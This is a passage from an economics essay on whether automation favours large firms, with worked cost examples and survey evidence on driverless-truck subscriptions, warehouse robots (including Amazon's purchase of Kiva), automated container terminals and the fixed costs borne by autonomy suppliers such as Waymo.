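The earlier formula for the break-even fleet was *n*\* = *F*/(*m*(*w* − *s*)), where *F* is the operator's yearly fixed cost. Suppose the supplier pays for the development and the control room and recovers the money through a fee of *p* dollars a mile. The operator's other running costs for autonomy are *r* dollars a mile. A fleet of *n* trucks then saves

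$$n\,m\,(w - r - p)$$

There is no *F* left. If the saving is positive for a thousand trucks, it is positive for one, and the break-even fleet disappears.

The fee must still leave the carrier a saving. Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) cites an industry estimate that driver labor costs about $1 a mile. With a fee of 85 cents and *r* at zero, the carrier saves 15 cents. Running the tractor twice as far saved another 11 cents in the earlier example, for a total of 26 cents a mile, or $52,000 a year for each truck.

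That margin is worth having for a fleet of any size, but it is thin. If the carrier still has $300,000 a year of its own fixed costs, such as yards and retrained dispatchers, it needs six trucks to cover them. With $3 million it needs 58, almost twice as many as in the original example, where the fixed cost was the same but the saving was 50 cents a mile. A subscription with a high fee could therefore raise the number of trucks a carrier needs to break even if it removed only part of the fixed cost.

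The economics are worse for an owner-operator. The average one earns about $70,000 a year, or 70 cents a mile on 100,000 miles. Replacing those earnings with an 85-cent fee adds 15 cents a mile in costs and saves 11 cents, so the owner would lose 4 cents a mile, or $8,000 a year. Freight rates would have to rise or the fee fall before one driverless truck could support its owner.

A mixed arrangement might work better. Suppose the owner drives 100,000 miles a year and the system drives another 100,000 while the owner sleeps. Interest and insurance are already paid, so each extra mile costs 18 cents in wear on the tractor and 85 cents for the fee. At the rates that give the owner 70 cents a mile, each extra mile brings in $1.10 after fuel, leaving a gain of 7 cents a mile, or $7,000 a year. One of Overdrive's readers hoped for this kind of subscription, but at Aurora's target price it would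 barely be worth the trouble.

### What could bring the size advantage back

A supplier can reintroduce *F* by requiring a minimum volume. If a carrier has to pay for at least 2 million miles a year at 85 cents a mile, it owes $1.7 million whether or not it runs them. If a driver costs $1 a mile and each truck covers 200,000 miles a year, the carrier needs nine trucks to save that much in driver costs. The orders from Hirschbach and Charger don't show how small an order Aurora would accept, but a young supplier with few sales staff has good reason to start with customers that want hundreds of trucks.

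Discounts would have a large effect because the margin is thin. A discount of 5 cents a mile for big buyers would raise their saving on driving from 15 cents to 20 and be worth $5 million a year to a fleet of 500.

Credit also favors large carriers, but only modestly. If a small carrier borrows at 12% and a large one at 6%, and each owes an average of $90,000 on a tractor, the small carrier pays $5,400 a year more in interest. If a driverless truck runs 200,000 miles a year instead of 100,000, that disadvantage falls from 5.4 cents a mile to 2.7. It would grow again if lenders worried about resale value and refused to lend to small carriers.

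Limited route coverage helps firms in certain places as much as it helps large ones. Aurora had 12 routes in May 2026, all in the southern half of the country, so a carrier whose customers are in Ohio can't subscribe at any price. A national carrier is more likely to have some freight on those routes, but a local firm based in Laredo has the same access.

For the next few years, the wait for trucks may matter more than any of these. By July, Aurora had allocated all of the 200 trucks it aimed to have running by the end of 2026. Hirschbach and Charger together want up to 1,000. That is a full year of output at the rate Aurora's contractor planned to reach, although Volvo's factory will add some. Aurora's production delays in November probably make the wait longer. A small carrier that orders in 2027 could wait until 2028 or later while larger rivals cut their rates. If it has to sell its trucks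 in the meantime, it will be too late to benefit from the offer of equal terms.

Aurora is shifting part of its fixed cost to a supplier. Aurora's *1Q23 Shareholder Letter* (2023) said that the parts maker Continental might spend over $300 million developing a later hardware kit, which Aurora would pay for by the mile. Aurora offers carriers much the same terms. Continental's successor, Aumovio, plans to start production in the second half of 2027.

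### Small buyers in China and Hungary

Small fleets of driverless vehicles already exist in parcel delivery. One outlet of ZTO, a Chinese parcel company, runs 12 driverless vans. Independent partners operate many of ZTO's outlets, so the buyer can be a fairly small local business. A van that carries parcels around one district needs no highway yards or repair crews along a 1,000-mile route, which keeps fixed costs down.

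But unlike a lone trucker, an outlet receives parcels every day from ZTO's national network, so it can keep its vans busy without looking for customers. The case is good evidence that a dozen machines can be enough, but weaker evidence that a small firm can manage without a large one to supply its work.

Some Hungarian firms obtain factory robots through integrators, companies that choose, install and program robots for customers that lack the engineers to do it themselves. An integrator can apply what it learns on one job to the next, so each customer pays for only part of the expertise. This lowers the barrier that seems to have kept the smallest French manufacturers from buying robots, but doesn't remove it, because the customer still pays for the installation before the robot has done any work.

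A leasing company could probably do more for a small carrier. It could order several hundred trucks, get the discount and the place in the queue, and rent them out one at a time with the driving system included. Aurora already lists Ryder, which leases trucks to carriers of all sizes, as a partner.

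## Warehousing: robots for hire and robots kept in-house

Warehouse operators can already hire robots by the month, much as small carriers might one day rent driverless trucks from a leasing company. In the best-known example of keeping robots in-house, Amazon bought the leading maker of warehouse robots in 2012 and kept its output for itself. Hiring is practical only for machines that can move to another site, so the type of equipment affects who can afford it.

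### Fixed systems and mobile robots

A fixed storage-and-retrieval system is a set of tall racks with cranes or shuttles that fetch goods along rails. It needs a high building, a strong floor without joints, and up to 20 times as much electrical capacity as other warehouse automation, according to *Applied Automation in the Warehouse Boosts Value Across Stakeholders* by Prologis, a warehouse landlord. A tenant that moved out at the end of its lease would probably lose much of what it spent on such a system.

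Mobile robots drive on an ordinary flat floor. Some carry whole shelves to a stationary worker, while others meet workers at the shelves and take away what they pick. Rick Faulk, then chief executive of the supplier Locus Robotics, said that pickers who push carts walk 12 to 15 miles a day, and that Locus's robots cut this to two or three (FreightWaves' *Quiet Logistics spinoff growing Robotics as a Service business (with video)*). Locus can get a building ready in three to four weeks, and an extra robot starts work about three minutes after being unpacked.

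An invented example shows how rented robots and fixed systems change the size of the smallest efficient warehouse. Suppose picking by hand costs 42 cents a unit. Rented robots halve that but cost 10 cents a unit to hire, which leaves a saving of 11 cents. Setting them up costs $100,000, or about $33,000 a year over a three-year contract. A fixed system saves 25 cents a unit but costs $1.5 million a year in interest and depreciation, however little the warehouse ships.

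| Units shipped a year | Rented mobile robots | Fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | lose $11,000 | loses $1.45 million |
| 1 million | save $77,000 | loses $1.25 million |
| 6 million | save $627,000 | breaks even |
| 12 million | save $1.29 million | saves $1.5 million |
| 20 million | save $2.17 million | saves $3.5 million |

The robots start to save money at about 300,000 units a year and the fixed system at 6 million. The fixed system is the better choice only above about 10.5 million, and only if the volume lasts. A warehouse that installs the fixed system at 12 million units and then loses half its volume saves nothing, while one with rented robots still saves more than $600,000 and can return some of them when the contract ends.

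Faulk put the practical minimum for Locus's robots at 25,000 square feet, 500 different products and a million units a year. That is about 4,000 units per working day, enough work for eight people each picking 60 an hour. Plenty of small businesses are below that size, but the minimum for a fixed system is much higher.

Prologis estimates that mobile and other modular systems need about a third as much capital as full automation and add about 1.5 times as much throughput per dollar. On these estimates, they deliver about half the throughput gain of full automation, so a very busy site may still want a fixed system. Prologis finds fixed systems in only 3% to 5% of warehouses, a share that has hardly changed since 2020, while mobile robots have spread from about 10% of modern American warehouses to at least 15%. Prologis benefits if tenants prefer equipment that suits ordinary buildings, but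 its figures are consistent with the economics.

### Adoption by size of building and firm

The best recent figures by building size come from L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation's Next Act*, a 2026 survey of 200 American managers who make decisions about automation. It rates warehouses from 0 (fully manual) to 4 (almost no workers).

| Average building size | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 (expected) |
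|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 square feet | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Over 1 million | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Large warehouses are well ahead in automation, but the gap between the largest and smallest narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.4 and may narrow a little more. However, a small warehouse could climb from 1.3 to 1.9 without buying a robot, because level 1 means management software and mostly manual work, and level 2 adds equipment such as conveyors. Firms with the largest buildings also plan to raise automation budgets by about 20% a year, compared with about 6% for firms with the smallest.

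L.E.K. advises investors in automation, and its survey results on profitability are somewhat inconsistent. More than 80% of respondents reported recovering their money within two years, which implies a return above 50% a year, but respondents typically reported returns of 20% to 40%. They may have measured payback and returns differently.

Trade surveys suggest that robots are now common. The trade association MHI and its partners surveyed 216 organizations in early 2025 and found that 48% used robots in their plants or warehouses, up from 23% three years earlier (Supply Chain Dive). More than half of the organizations had under $50 million in annual revenue. Supply Chain Management Review's *Research Report* puts the share at 52% in 2026. Even if the 216 organizations had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the rise from 48% to 52% may be noise.

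The survey respondents probably aren't a random sample. People who answer surveys about warehouse robots tend to be interested in them, and the sponsors have equipment to promote. Peerless Research Group, which worked on the MHI survey, also surveyed warehouses with the equipment maker Kardex. Kardex's *2026 Integrated Warehouse Systems Survey Report* says that most are still fully manual. In another Peerless survey, of about 120 equipment buyers, 30% used mobile robots that work alongside people, but only 12% had fully automated picking. *What Logistics Management's 2026 Automation Study Reveals About the Future of Warehousing*, a summary by the software vendor Made4net, also puts the use of storage-and-retrieval systems at 36%, far above Prologis's 3% to 5%. The survey includes simpler equipment such as carousels, and it probably counts a firm with one automated site out of ten as a user.

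Official figures are much lower. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the Census Bureau survey that Firooz and colleagues used, which covered more than 300,000 American firms in all sectors. From 2016 to 2018, 2% of firms used robots, and these firms employed 15.7% of workers. Within narrowly defined industries, 5.1% of the largest 1% of firms used robots, compared with 1.7% of firms just above the median. The paper attributes this gap to the fixed cost of fitting equipment into a business, which for factory robots can reach four times the price of the machine.

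The official and trade figures cover different populations and years, so the true share for warehouses in 2026 could be almost anywhere between them. The Census Bureau also classifies automatic retrieval systems as "dedicated equipment", a category that 19.6% of firms used. In Europe, robot use also rose with firm size in 2018, when more than 25% of firms with at least 250 employees used robots, compared with 5% of small firms (Science|Business' *A quarter of EU's large companies use robots*).

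American retailers spent $3.55 billion on robots in 2022, up 170% in a year and second only to manufacturers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*. Manufacturing, retail and construction together accounted for 88% of the total, leaving at most $1.5 billion for all other industries, including logistics. Retailers' own warehouses therefore seem to get far more robots than warehouses for hire. The figures record purchases, so they probably understate robot use by firms that rent.

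### Robots by the month

Under robots-as-a-service, the supplier owns the robots and the warehouse pays a periodic or per-use fee that includes maintenance and software. In 2020 Locus charged up to $100,000 to set up a site, then a monthly fee for each robot, on contracts of one to three years. Customers could rent more robots for busy periods at a higher price.

These loans are useful because warehouses have uneven workloads. Suppose a toy seller needs 10 robots for most of the year and 30 in November and December. If it buys 30, it pays for 360 robot-months a year. If it rents 10 all year and borrows 20 for two months, it pays for 160. Even if the loans cost twice as much per month, the bill is equivalent to 200 robot-months. But many retailers are busiest in the same weeks, and a supplier can't lend one robot to all of them at once, which probably explains the higher price.

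Mid-sized firms do hire robots. Superior Communications, which distributes mobile phone accessories, chose a supplier partly because it offered hire, and is installing 37 picking robots in Tennessee, Supply Chain Dive reported. Hire is the main way to pay for professional service robots in the United States, though outright sale still leads worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The worldwide hire fleet had just over 24,500 professional service robots in 2024, while suppliers sold more than 199,000 that year (International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025)).

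Hiring robots removes most of the capital cost, but the customer still has to connect them to its stock and order software. It also depends on the supplier for repairs and future prices, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Smart Warehousing* warns. A carrier that subscribes to a driving system has the same problem, but a warehouse can go back to picking by hand fairly quickly.

### Sharing an automated warehouse

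A firm too small even for rented robots can put its stock in another company's warehouse and pay by the unit or order. In the earlier example, a seller that ships 200,000 units a year would lose money on any automation. Sixty such sellers in one building ship 12 million, enough to justify a fixed system. Their busy seasons may also differ, so a building that handles garden tools and toys has steadier work than one that handles only toys.

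Companies that run shared warehouses have a strong reason to be large. DHL's contract logistics division spent more than €1 billion on automation in three years and signed a memorandum in 2025 for over 1,000 more robots from Boston Dynamics, according to Massow (2026), in *Autonomous Warehouses 2026*. Small competitors could not match that budget, though they could rent robots. Automation may therefore put pressure on small warehouse companies while helping the small sellers they serve.

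Spending on big automation projects already depends on a few buyers. The research firm Interact Analysis attributes the recent growth in orders to rising project prices and a few very large investments (Robotics 24/7's *Warehouse automation order intake up by 7%*).

### Amazon and Kiva

Kiva Systems made squat robots that slid under a shelf, lifted it and carried it to a worker. Quiet Logistics, a Massachusetts company that packed and shipped orders for online shops, began using them in 2009 and wrote its own software around them. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in March 2012. Kiva said it would go on selling to other retailers, but Amazon soon took all the robots Kiva made, according to *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016). In April 2015 Amazon renamed the company Amazon Robotics and encouraged would-be buyers to have Amazon pack and ship their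 orders instead.

The remaining customers could no longer add more robots to those they had. As their contracts ran out, they found almost nothing comparable on sale, and start-ups took about four years to offer replacements (Star Tribune). Walmart, Macy's and Target still had no widespread robot systems in 2016.

By then Amazon had about 30,000 Kiva robots in 17 warehouses, according to Supply Chain Digest. An Amazon executive estimated that they had cut operating expenses by about 20%, and Deutsche Bank put the saving at $22 million for each new warehouse. If that is a yearly figure, 17 warehouses would save $374 million a year and recover Kiva's price in just over two years, not counting the cost of the robots. A retailer with three warehouses would take almost 12 years, so buying the supplier made sense mainly for a company with many warehouses.

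Amazon had more than 520,000 of the robots ten years after the purchase (Amazon), and it deployed its millionth robot of any kind in mid-2025 (The Robot Report, *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot*, 2025). That is an increase of about 160,000 a year. Suppliers in the federation's sample sold 102,900 transport and logistics robots worldwide in 2024, so Amazon may have built more robots for itself than all of those suppliers sold. The comparison is rough because the million may include robots that Amazon has since retired, and the 520,000 covered only one kind.

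Amazon can also afford expensive mistakes. In October 2025 it unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, but by February 2026 it had stopped using the system, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon says some of the technology will go into other projects. A company whose only warehouse was built around such a system would have been in serious trouble. In June 2026 Amazon presented another robot as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

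### Did the purchase shut rivals out?

Amazon's purchase of Kiva did so for a few years, but it also left customers who knew what the robots could do with nowhere to buy them. Quiet Logistics developed its own robots in secret for three years and spun them off as Locus in 2015. Former Kiva executives founded 6 River Systems. Tobe listed seven start-ups in 2016, as well as two established German and Swiss suppliers with products much like Kiva's. One industry watcher quoted in TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* credits the purchase with creating the entire sector.

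That claim is probably too strong. One of Tobe's start-ups, GreyOrange, grew by supplying Indian online retailers, which would have wanted robots regardless of who owned Kiva. Suppliers from the Asia-Pacific region now account for almost 84% of mobile robots sold for moving goods within warehouses and factories, according to *Sales of mobile robots in intralogistics are increasing worldwide* (2025). Kiva's success may have inspired some of them, but they are unlikely to have needed Amazon to withdraw it from sale.

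Amazon's purchase of Kiva probably gave it a head start of several years and gave its rivals a wider choice later. Large rivals have at least partly caught up. Walmart told investors that automation handles more than half of its fulfillment center volume, according to Prologis. If Amazon had let Kiva sell to everyone, Kiva might have kept most of the market, and small warehouses might now face one dominant supplier. A purchase like this would do more lasting harm in industries where replacements take much longer to develop than warehouse robots did.

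### Few warehouses, many sellers

Amazon now sells fulfillment (storing, packing and shipping) to outside companies, as the rival robot supplier Exotec notes. Concentration can therefore rise among warehouse operators without rising among the sellers who use them. If one company shipped everything for 10,000 equal sellers, the HHI would be 10,000 for fulfillment and 1 for the sellers. New sellers may even find it easier to enter, because they no longer have to rent a building, hire pickers or choose a robot.

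Retail could still concentrate for other reasons. Prologis estimates that the leading adopters of automation among North American retailers gained more than 7 percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2025. The estimate is rough, and the period includes the pandemic, which helped large online retailers whether or not they had robots.

A seller that shares a warehouse takes on some of the risk that Quiet Logistics took with Kiva, since a rival could buy the warehouse company. In 2021 the clothing chain American Eagle Outfitters agreed to buy Quiet itself, whose clients had included Zara and Bonobos. Moving stock to another warehouse is a nuisance, but much easier than replacing robots that nobody else makes. Leaving Amazon's warehouses is harder for a seller that also finds its customers through Amazon, so Amazon can raise its fees with less risk of losing the business.

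## Container ports: automation where volume is already guaranteed

Ports are the best place to examine volume risk, the chance that too little work arrives to cover the fixed costs. A terminal operator that automates attaches rails and cranes to a site it usually leases, and it can recover the money only from ships that call there. By contrast, a seller can move its stock out of a shared warehouse, and a warehouse can return rented robots.

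### From the ship to the gate

Quay cranes lift containers off a ship. Vehicles carry them to the yard, where other cranes stack them until a truck, a train or another ship takes them away. Trucks enter and leave through a gate, where cameras can read container numbers in place of a clerk. The ten largest American container ports all use at least some technology that tracks or directs containers, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

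Replacing machine drivers is much less common. Researchers call a terminal semi-automated if its yard cranes stack containers without drivers, and fully automated if the vehicles between quay and yard are driverless too. Quay cranes are the hardest to automate. A few terminals, including some in Rotterdam, Shanghai and Qingdao, have moved their quay crane drivers to a control room but still need them.

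### What happens when the ships don't come

A trucking company can try one driverless truck, but a terminal operator has to buy most of an automated system before it moves the first container, because the yard cranes, vehicles and control software have to work together. The fully automated Long Beach Container Terminal in California cost $1.3 billion, though that included merging two older terminals and reclaiming land from the sea. An operator that converts a working terminal also loses some capacity during the work and runs two systems side by side. Once an automated terminal is built, its layout is difficult to change.

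Two hypothetical terminals can each handle 2 million containers a year. The conventional one costs $60 million a year for its site and equipment, plus $120 for each container handled. The automated one costs $105 million a year, plus $90 a container.

| Containers a year | Conventional, per container | Automated, per container |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $150 | $142.50 |
| 1.5 million | $160 | $160 |
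| 1 million | $180 | $195 |
| 600,000 | $220 | $265 |

Automation saves 5% at full capacity, but costs 8% more at half capacity and 20% more at 30% capacity. Wages matter as much as volume. If lower dockworker wages reduced the savings from automation to $15 a container, the automated terminal would need 3 million containers to break even, which is more than it can handle.

Container ports risk having too little traffic to fill their capacity. Based on traffic and capacity figures in *Ownership structure of major terminal operators in the EU* (Maatsch and Gáborová, 2025), the EU's 30 largest container ports together ran at about 73% of capacity in 2024. Ports count containers in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), so a standard 40-foot container counts as two. Wilhelmshaven in Germany handled 784,000 TEU, or 29% of its 2.7 million TEU capacity.

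An automated terminal that is short of ships might still threaten a conventional rival by cutting prices. Once it has paid for its equipment, an extra container costs it only $90, so it gains from any price above that, while the conventional terminal loses money on an extra container below $120. But at $115, the automated terminal would earn only $25 a container towards its $105 million in fixed costs, and it would need 4.2 million containers to cover them, twice its capacity. It could undercut its rival for a while, but at great expense.

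APM Terminals, a sister company of the shipping line Maersk, opened a $540 million semi-automated terminal in Virginia in 2007. A recession followed, the state port authority's terminals competed for the same cargo, and the new terminal ran far below capacity. Automation did not help APM gain control of the port, and in 2010 it leased the terminal to the authority. Five years later, with both sites under its control and the competition over, the authority decided to buy automated stacking cranes for one of its own terminals.

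A terminal operator also has to recover the cost of automation before its lease ends, much like a mining contractor that pays for its own network under a short contract. An operator near the end of its lease may refuse to automate a busy terminal unless the port authority extends the lease first.

### Which terminals have automated

In *Container Terminal Automation*, Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022) listed every automated terminal they could find, 63 in all, of which 18 were fully automated. Drewry had put the share of terminals with automation in 2018 at just over 3% of about 1,300. The later count would be nearly 5% of that total.

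Most of the 63 terminals are large, but there is no clear minimum size. Twelve had a capacity of less than a million TEU, though the trade press often says automation needs at least that much. Sixteen were in seven of the world's ten busiest container ports, and 19 were in ports outside the top hundred.

Steady volume seems to matter too. Shipping lines can move ship-to-ship transfers to a different hub fairly easily, while imports and exports for the region behind a port are steadier. Only one fully automated terminal was in a port that relies almost entirely on ship-to-ship transfers, but semi-automated terminals were in ports of every kind, so the pattern is weak. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, was firmer in *Container Port Automation* (2021). According to a summary in Freight News, it concluded that automation suits terminals with a fairly stable market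 and guaranteed throughput, and that terminals with fluctuating traffic would do better to keep the flexibility of less automation.

A shipping line that owns a terminal can guarantee some of the terminal's volume by sending its own ships there, but not all of it, as APM's experience in Virginia shows. Shipping lines ran 14 of the 63 terminals.

### Lower wage bills, uncertain savings

The best evidence on whether automation gave operators the benefits they wanted is a survey of managers at 32 automated terminals. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023) reported it in a follow-up article, also called *Container Terminal Automation*. The managers rated from 0 to 7 how much each of 14 factors had mattered in the decision to automate, and then how much benefit each had brought.

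Labor costs mostly fell as hoped. Of the 13 terminals that had given lower labor costs the highest score as a reason to automate, 11 also gave the result the highest score. The cost of handling a container, which also includes equipment, was more disappointing. For this cost, 38% of managers rated the benefit below its original importance. The shortfall was largest in Europe and close to zero in Asia. American terminals reported the smallest labor savings, probably because their contracts with dockworkers protect jobs or wages.

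These scores are only a rough guide because a drop from 6 to 5 can't be converted into dollars, and managers may rate their own decisions too favorably. The sample also omits projects that operators abandoned, such as those at London Thamesport and in Copenhagen. Even so, 19 of the 31 terminals that answered a question about payback reported a period of more than six years, which is slow for a technology that is supposed to give operators a decisive advantage.

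In 2017, McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people from ports, equipment suppliers, shipping companies and universities about automated terminals.

| | What respondents expected | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 25% to 55% lower | 15% to 35% lower |
| Productivity | 10% to 35% higher | 7% to 15% lower |

McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal needed operating costs 25% lower than a conventional terminal's to justify the investment, or costs 10% lower and productivity 30% higher. Many automated terminals were near the 25% target, but they were also slower. At some, the return on capital was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

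### Why automated terminals are often no faster

Automation mainly removes people from the yard, while a shipping line cares most about how quickly the quay cranes empty its ship. Those cranes can move only as fast as the vehicles that serve them. The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 crane moves an hour but at first managed 20, because it had too few vehicles to carry containers to the yard. Open-top containers and unusual weights also interrupt an automated system and require people to step in. One terminal manager told Knatz and colleagues that remotely operated quay cranes took 20% to 30% longer per move than cranes with a driver on board.

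Slower cranes can cancel the savings on wages. An executive told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged a little over 20 moves an hour, compared with the high 30s at many conventional ones. Suppose five cranes unload 5,000 containers. At 38 moves an hour they take 26 hours, and at 22 they take 45. If the ship costs $60,000 a day to run, the delay costs the shipping line almost $10 a container, more than the $7.50 that automation saved at full capacity in the earlier example. The line would want a discount, or the terminal would have to buy more cranes. The executive may have compared poor automated terminals with good conventional ones, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

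Automated terminals have advantages that crane speed doesn't measure. They perform more predictably, and their yard cranes can rearrange the stacks when no ship is in port. But they gain less from longer running hours than trucks do, because a conventional terminal can already work around the clock by hiring more shifts. The Chinese terminals in the survey ran day and night before they automated.

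Later research disagrees on whether automation makes terminals more productive. CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023) reports that Genís Majoral and Sergi Saurí found no such evidence after comparing productivity figures, interviewing people in the industry and using the World Bank's index of port performance. They also noted that the problems of the first automated terminal, which opened in Rotterdam in 1993, had persisted. GAO heard of gains in efficiency, but also of one port whose automated equipment was slower than conventional equipment. The International Transport Forum concluded that a port's size, location, specialization and organization affect its performance more than automation does. However, *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, in the Port of Barcelona's magazine PierNext, cites research that found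 higher and steadier productivity in most cases, and says costs per container fall if there is enough traffic.

On the other side, Nacht and Henry (2022), in a study sponsored by port employers, report that two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach more than doubled the number of containers they processed, and attribute the increase to efficiency gains. If these are TraPac and Long Beach Container Terminal, both also gained land as they automated, so part of the increase came from the extra space. A study for the dockworkers' union found that automation at two terminals in the same ports had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain.

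A terminal in a high-wage port with full berths can probably lower its costs by automating, but the gain is modest, and competing terminals nearby can buy the same cranes. Neither the savings nor the speed of automated terminals looks great enough to drive conventional terminals out of a port.

### Slow spread, led by China

Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automation, or 9.0% of about 850 terminals of relevant size. Most of the apparent rise from an earlier 5% comes from leaving small terminals out of the total. The number of automated terminals has grown by only 13 since Knatz and colleagues' list, whereas a 2019 forecast was for 200 within five years. Automated terminals cover 14.7% of total terminal area because they are larger, averaging 74.7 hectares against 51.7 for terminals in general. Since 2021, growth has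 been fastest among terminals that also have automated or remotely controlled quay cranes.

China has more automated terminals built or under construction than any other country, according to Global Times' *2025 Annual Report* (2025). This doesn't prove that automation is profitable, because Chinese operators had other motives too. In Knatz and colleagues' survey, the six Chinese terminals rated the chance to test and show off new technology at 6.0 out of 7 as a reason to automate, compared with 1.2 for the six American ones. They rated public subsidies at 3.5, compared with 0.3. The Chinese terminals may well be profitable, since they also reported much larger labor savings and greater benefits in handling big ships than the American terminals did.

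In November 2026 the Hamburg operator HHLA cut its earnings forecast after automation delays and strikes reduced traffic (Strong, 2026, *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput*). Boston Consulting Group and an industry committee found a widening gap between ports' adoption of AI and the commercial returns from it (Bylett, 2026, *AI commercial returns questioned*), though AI in ports covers much more than driverless cranes.

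### Did automation concentrate the operators?

Terminal ownership in Europe is already fairly concentrated. Maatsch and Gáborová divided the capacity of the 30 largest EU ports among operators according to their financial stakes.

| Operator | Main owner | Capacity, million TEU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIL | MSC, a shipping line | 22.4 | 19% |
| PSA | Singapore's state investment company | 14.5 | 12% |
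| APM Terminals | Maersk, a shipping group | 14.2 | 12% |
| COSCO Ports | Chinese state shipping group | 11.0 | 9% |
| Eurogate | two German companies | 10.9 | 9% |
| Hutchison Ports | Hong Kong conglomerate | 10.7 | 9% |

The top four have 52% of capacity. The HHI on these figures is just under 1,000, more than three times the worldwide level, although the data may count some stakes twice.

Most of this came from purchases, leases and new ventures by shipping lines. PSA took over a leading Antwerp operator in 2002, and MSC and Maersk set up their terminal companies in 2000 and 2001. Only eight automated terminals existed worldwide before the 2008 financial crisis. COSCO bought control of the port authority at Piraeus, Greece, in 2016. MSC has since bought into HHLA, which already had automated terminals in Hamburg, but the deal also gave MSC a stake in HHLA's large rail business.

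According to India Seatrade News, Drewry attributes the fast growth of several operators in 2025 to acquisitions. *Liners put head in front* (Bylett, 2026) reports that shipping lines were prominent among the buyers of terminals between May and September 2026.

The large groups' holdings also suggest that automation did not cause the industry's concentration. Around 2021, Hutchison, APM and PSA were involved in 161 terminals, of which 16 were automated. That is about twice the industry rate, but 90% of their terminals were conventional. Their automated terminals tend to be big, so the automated share of their traffic would be higher.

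If automation led to local monopolies, single-owner ports should be among the most automated. Maatsch and Gáborová found that three of the 30 ports they studied had only one owner: Aarhus in Denmark, Gothenburg in Sweden and Leixões in Portugal. None of the three had a terminal on the 2022 list of automated terminals, and neither did Piraeus, where COSCO runs the largest terminal. Rotterdam had four fully automated terminals and several competing owners. The three single-owner ports each handle less than a million TEU a year, so they are probably too small to attract either a second operator or automated cranes.

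An operator's size could help it automate. At 24 of the 31 terminals that described how they automated, the operator itself connected the equipment and software. McKinsey's respondents said that even experienced engineers can take five years to train for such work. A group with 50 terminals can reuse those engineers in a way that a company with one terminal can't. But small companies have automated too. Knatz and colleagues counted 18 independent port companies with automated terminals, 16 of which ran only one or two each.

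Automation could still make ports more concentrated. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Potential Impacts of Container Terminal Automation* suggests that denser automated yards might cause less productive terminals in the same port to close, and that the largest ships might favor automated ports. Both effects depend on productivity gains that the evidence doesn't yet show clearly. Bidding for leases is a more plausible route to concentration. If a port authority expects every bidder to build an automated terminal for a billion dollars or more, few companies will bid. The authority could buy the cranes itself and invite operators to bid for a finished terminal, but it would then bear the loss if the ships went elsewhere.

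## Suppliers of autonomy: where the largest fixed costs sit

An autonomy supplier takes fixed costs away from all its customers, much as a port authority that buys the cranes itself takes a fixed cost away from the companies bidding to run the terminal. The supplier pays for developing the driving system, proving that it is safe, mapping the places where it runs and staffing a control room to help vehicles that get stuck. The size of these costs limits how many suppliers an industry can support.

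### Development, safety testing and maps

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has raised more than $27 billion since 2020 and sells about 500,000 rides a week at roughly $20 each, according to the investor newsletter Platform Aeronaut (2026). That is about $520 million a year, so Waymo has raised around 50 times its yearly revenue. Some of the money went into cars and depots. S&P Global Mobility (2025) considers profits uncertain until robotaxi companies are large enough to spread their costs.

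Safety is expensive to prove because serious accidents are rare. If a system has *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of none in *M* miles is

$$e^{-rM}$$

which falls to 5% when *rM* reaches 3. At the human rate of about two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a supplier would need 150 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its system was safer. One such crash along the way would raise the distance to about 240 million. A carrier with 30 driverless trucks would need 25 years to drive 150 million miles, while 1,000 trucks could do it in nine months. Suppliers can learn something sooner from minor crashes and simulations, and regulators don't wait for this much proof. Waymo drove over 13 million autonomous test miles before it had full permission to charge for rides in California, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber Is Quietly Winning the AV Rideshare Setup* (2026).

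Mapping costs depend on the area covered. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reprinted Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars in about 860 square kilometers, and Houston had just over 50 in 130 square kilometers. Houston therefore had over three times as much ground to map per car, and a second supplier there would have to map the same streets. EVMagz reports that Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless delivery vans, says its system doesn't need detailed maps. If that works well, it removes a cost that favors whichever supplier is already in a city.

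### Sharing remote assistants

Remote assistants answer a vehicle's requests for help but usually don't drive it. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

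The number of assistants a supplier needs depends on the load, the average number of requests in progress at once. If vehicles make 48 requests an hour and each takes five minutes, the load is 4. Four assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review a standard rule for the number of staff *s*, given a load *λ*:

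$$s = \lambda + \beta\sqrt{\lambda}$$

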